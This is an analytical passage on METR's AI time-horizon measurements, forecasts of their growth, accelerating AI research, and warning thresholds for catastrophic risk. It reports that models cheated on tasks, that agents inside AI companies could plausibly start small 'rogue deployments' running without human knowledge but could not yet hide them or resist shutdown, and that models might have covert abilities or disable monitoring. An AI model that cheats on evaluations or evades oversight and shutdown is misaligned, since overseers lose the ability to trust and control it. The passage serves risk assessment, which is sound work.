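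The projection was cautious by the standards of the time. After about seven months of growth from 2 hours 42 minutes, the time horizon would reach about 5 hours if it doubled every seven months and about 9 hours if it doubled every four. Reaching 20 hours would have required a doubling every ten or eleven weeks. But the resampling covers only uncertainty about the past trend, so the one-in-40 figure leaves out the chance that the trend would change. METR also noted that it had been making forward projections for only eight months.

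OpenAI's public models apparently stayed under the limit for the six months. METR added GPT-5.4 to its page of horizons on 10 April but did not post its warning about measurements above 16 hours until 8 May, when it added Mythos Preview. This suggests that GPT-5.4's measured horizon was below 16 hours.

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about five weeks after the six months ended. But by METR's own 60-day allowance, OpenAI could have had a similar model in-house in late April, within the period. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is inside the limit if cheating counts as failure and far outside it if cheating counts as success, so nobody can say whether the projection held for OpenAI's internal models.

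The horizons of Anthropic's models grew faster. Claude Opus 4.6 joined METR's page on 20 February with a horizon of about 12 hours, close to the 13 hours 25 minutes projected for OpenAI two months later. Mythos Preview followed in May with at least 16 hours. Part of the difference from the projection arises because METR changed its tasks in January, which lengthened its measured horizon for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11 per cent. Adjusting the projection by the same percentages would raise it to between 15 and 21 hours. Opus 4.6 would fall below that range, while Mythos Preview could fall within or above it.

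METR's claim covered only OpenAI's models, so Anthropic's results don't refute it. But an argument about catastrophe in general has to cover the strongest system anyone has, and a projection from one company's record does not. If four developers each had an independent one-in-40 chance of beating their own projection, at least one would do so about 10 per cent of the time.

### Cotra's forecast

Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026 needed revising within weeks. At the time of the forecast, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

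Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its horizon. On 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative, although no model had yet passed its median. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours, and ten months of the year remained. Cotra's new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure one that long.

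METR's November tests indicated a time horizon of a working week, which is at the upper end of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. The comparison is loose because the November tasks include more open-ended work, which agents do worse. Still, Cotra knew the data well, and the two forecasts, made seven weeks apart, differed by a factor of four. That is two doublings, which at the November rate changes how long a margin lasts by about seven months.

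Cotra also argued that a margin measured against a work-year might end early because longer projects are easier to divide into smaller tasks. A one-hour debugging job can hardly be split up at all, but a month-long project can be split up fairly well, and a project of several working years nearly always can. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the tasks. If "consistently" means 80 per cent of the time, the matching 50 per cent horizon is 320 to 480 hours. At the November rate, agents would reach that in about a year.

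Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take two months. That is about 340 working hours, and a 50 per cent horizon of that length is also less than a year away. Both figures are guesses, but they suggest that a 2,000-hour operation would stay out of reach for 11 to 13 months, compared with the 20 months that the formula gives when nobody can split it.

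### When the trend changes

METR's 2025 conclusion did not cover sudden breaks in the trend, but a gradual change can also shorten a margin, particularly if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

AI progress seems to have started speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that Anthropic had never before shared with an outside evaluator. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

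Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

The pace doubled on Epoch's general index of ability, which doesn't mean that horizons will double twice as fast. If they did from now on, a margin of 50 would last ten months instead of 20, or between seven and 16 months across METR's range of doubling times. These figures may be too short, because the 3.6-month doubling time probably already includes some of the acceleration.

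The smaller margin also changes the forecaster's comparison with past breakthroughs. In 2025, closing the gap within six months would have required growth ten times as fast as the trend. To close a 50-fold gap in six months, horizons would have to double every 32 days, which is 3.4 times as fast as the November rate. The forecaster's 3 per cent estimate was for the wider gap, so it doesn't apply to the narrower one.

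Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubled pace without extra growth in computing power rules out the strongest claims that computing power is the bottleneck, though it could still become one later. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't keep accelerating.

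The formula for time left assumes a constant doubling time, so it would overestimate the time left if progress kept accelerating. Suppose each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. A margin of 50 would then last 16 months, not much less than the 20 months it would last at a constant doubling time. But the doubling times would never add up to more than 36 months, so even a margin of a million would be gone within three years.

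Such changes appear late in the public record. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.

If a developer's best internal model is some months ahead of anything public, the margin is also shorter by that many months. METR's 60-day allowance for this lead corresponded to a 1.2-fold increase in horizon when horizons doubled every seven months, and it corresponds to a nearly 1.5-fold increase at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Sixty days may be too few. METR (2026) recorded its observations on a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before they appeared in the model's system card, so the snapshot was at least 47 days old when the card came out.

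### What risk assessments rest on now

Companies and evaluators still judge risk to be low mainly because the systems lack certain abilities, but they now seldom express the missing ability as a number of hours. For example, in spring METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR criticised the small sample in Anthropic's staff survey and noted that the company had counted a missing answer as negative. It said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key domain.

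METR then tried a broader method, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026). It gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and combined benchmarks with open-ended challenges, records of misbehaviour and tests of monitoring. When progress was easy to check, agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

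METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. This is also an inability argument, but it depends on defenders investigating and trying to shut the agents down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

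The case on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has eight claims. Only the first, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, directly concerns a lack of ability. The others cover how likely the models are to be misaligned, whether safeguards would catch them, and whether Anthropic has considered the right threats. None of the claims sets a task length. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would invalidate any estimate, in months, of how long a margin would last.

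According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post that explains the report to security specialists, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

METR reviewed both parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the conclusion rests mainly on limited ability, it weakens with each new model,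 and the review offers nothing to replace that support.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date its findings applied to. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would double about once in that time.

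Evaluations of single models have changed as well. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. For Mythos 5.2, METR saw a substantial improvement on work that is easy to check, based mostly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. It was uncertain but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. These judgements depend heavily on the developer's candour, and an outsider could not calculate a doubling time from them.

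### A horizon as a warning sign

Measured time horizons can be useful as a warning even if they don't work as a limit. They only need to rise as the danger rises, early enough for people to respond, whereas a limit requires a short horizon to rule out harm by every route. If the warning errs on the side of caution, people do some unnecessary work.

The alarm level depends on how long the response takes. If people need L months to prepare, and the danger begins at a horizon of R, the alarm should go off at

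threshold = R / 2^(L/D)

With R at 2,000 hours and a year of preparation, the threshold for raising the alarm is about 610 hours if horizons double every seven months and about 200 if they double every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, allowing two more months for unreleased models and one for testing and publication lowers the threshold to about 110 hours. If the longest necessary task takes a working month of 170 hours, the threshold for a year's notice at that rate is 17 hours, which Mythos Preview probably reached in spring 2026.

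An alarm works only within the range the test can measure, and METR's January suite could not have reliably shown when a model passed 110 hours. A single release can also push the horizon well past a threshold, as when Opus 4.6 more than doubled Opus 4.5's figure. The alarm should therefore go off when the top of the uncertainty interval crosses the threshold, even if the central estimate has not. Under that rule, Opus 4.6, whose interval reached 66 hours, would have set off a 40-hour alarm in February 2026. The central estimates did not reach about 40 hours until around November.

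METR's findings help show where thresholds belong. It judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment when the best measured horizons were between about 12 and 16 hours, well short of the 40 hours Rein suggested in 2025. Starting a small deployment is much easier than keeping it running while people search for it, so the two need different thresholds. Matching horizons to observed abilities is slow, and a new kind of model could have different abilities at the same horizon, but this method relies on what people have seen agents do instead of a guess about what a catastrophe requires.

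Sabotage inside a developer or a mass cyberattack may not require a long horizon, so the harm might come before any warning based on horizons. These risks need other indicators, such as successful break-ins during tests or attempts to disable monitoring.

A warning threshold is also useful only if someone acts when a model crosses it. METR judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold in July, and the public learned of this in November. A developer that wanted notice one full doubling of the time horizon in advance would have to test its internal models during training and decide beforehand what it would stop doing when one crossed the threshold.
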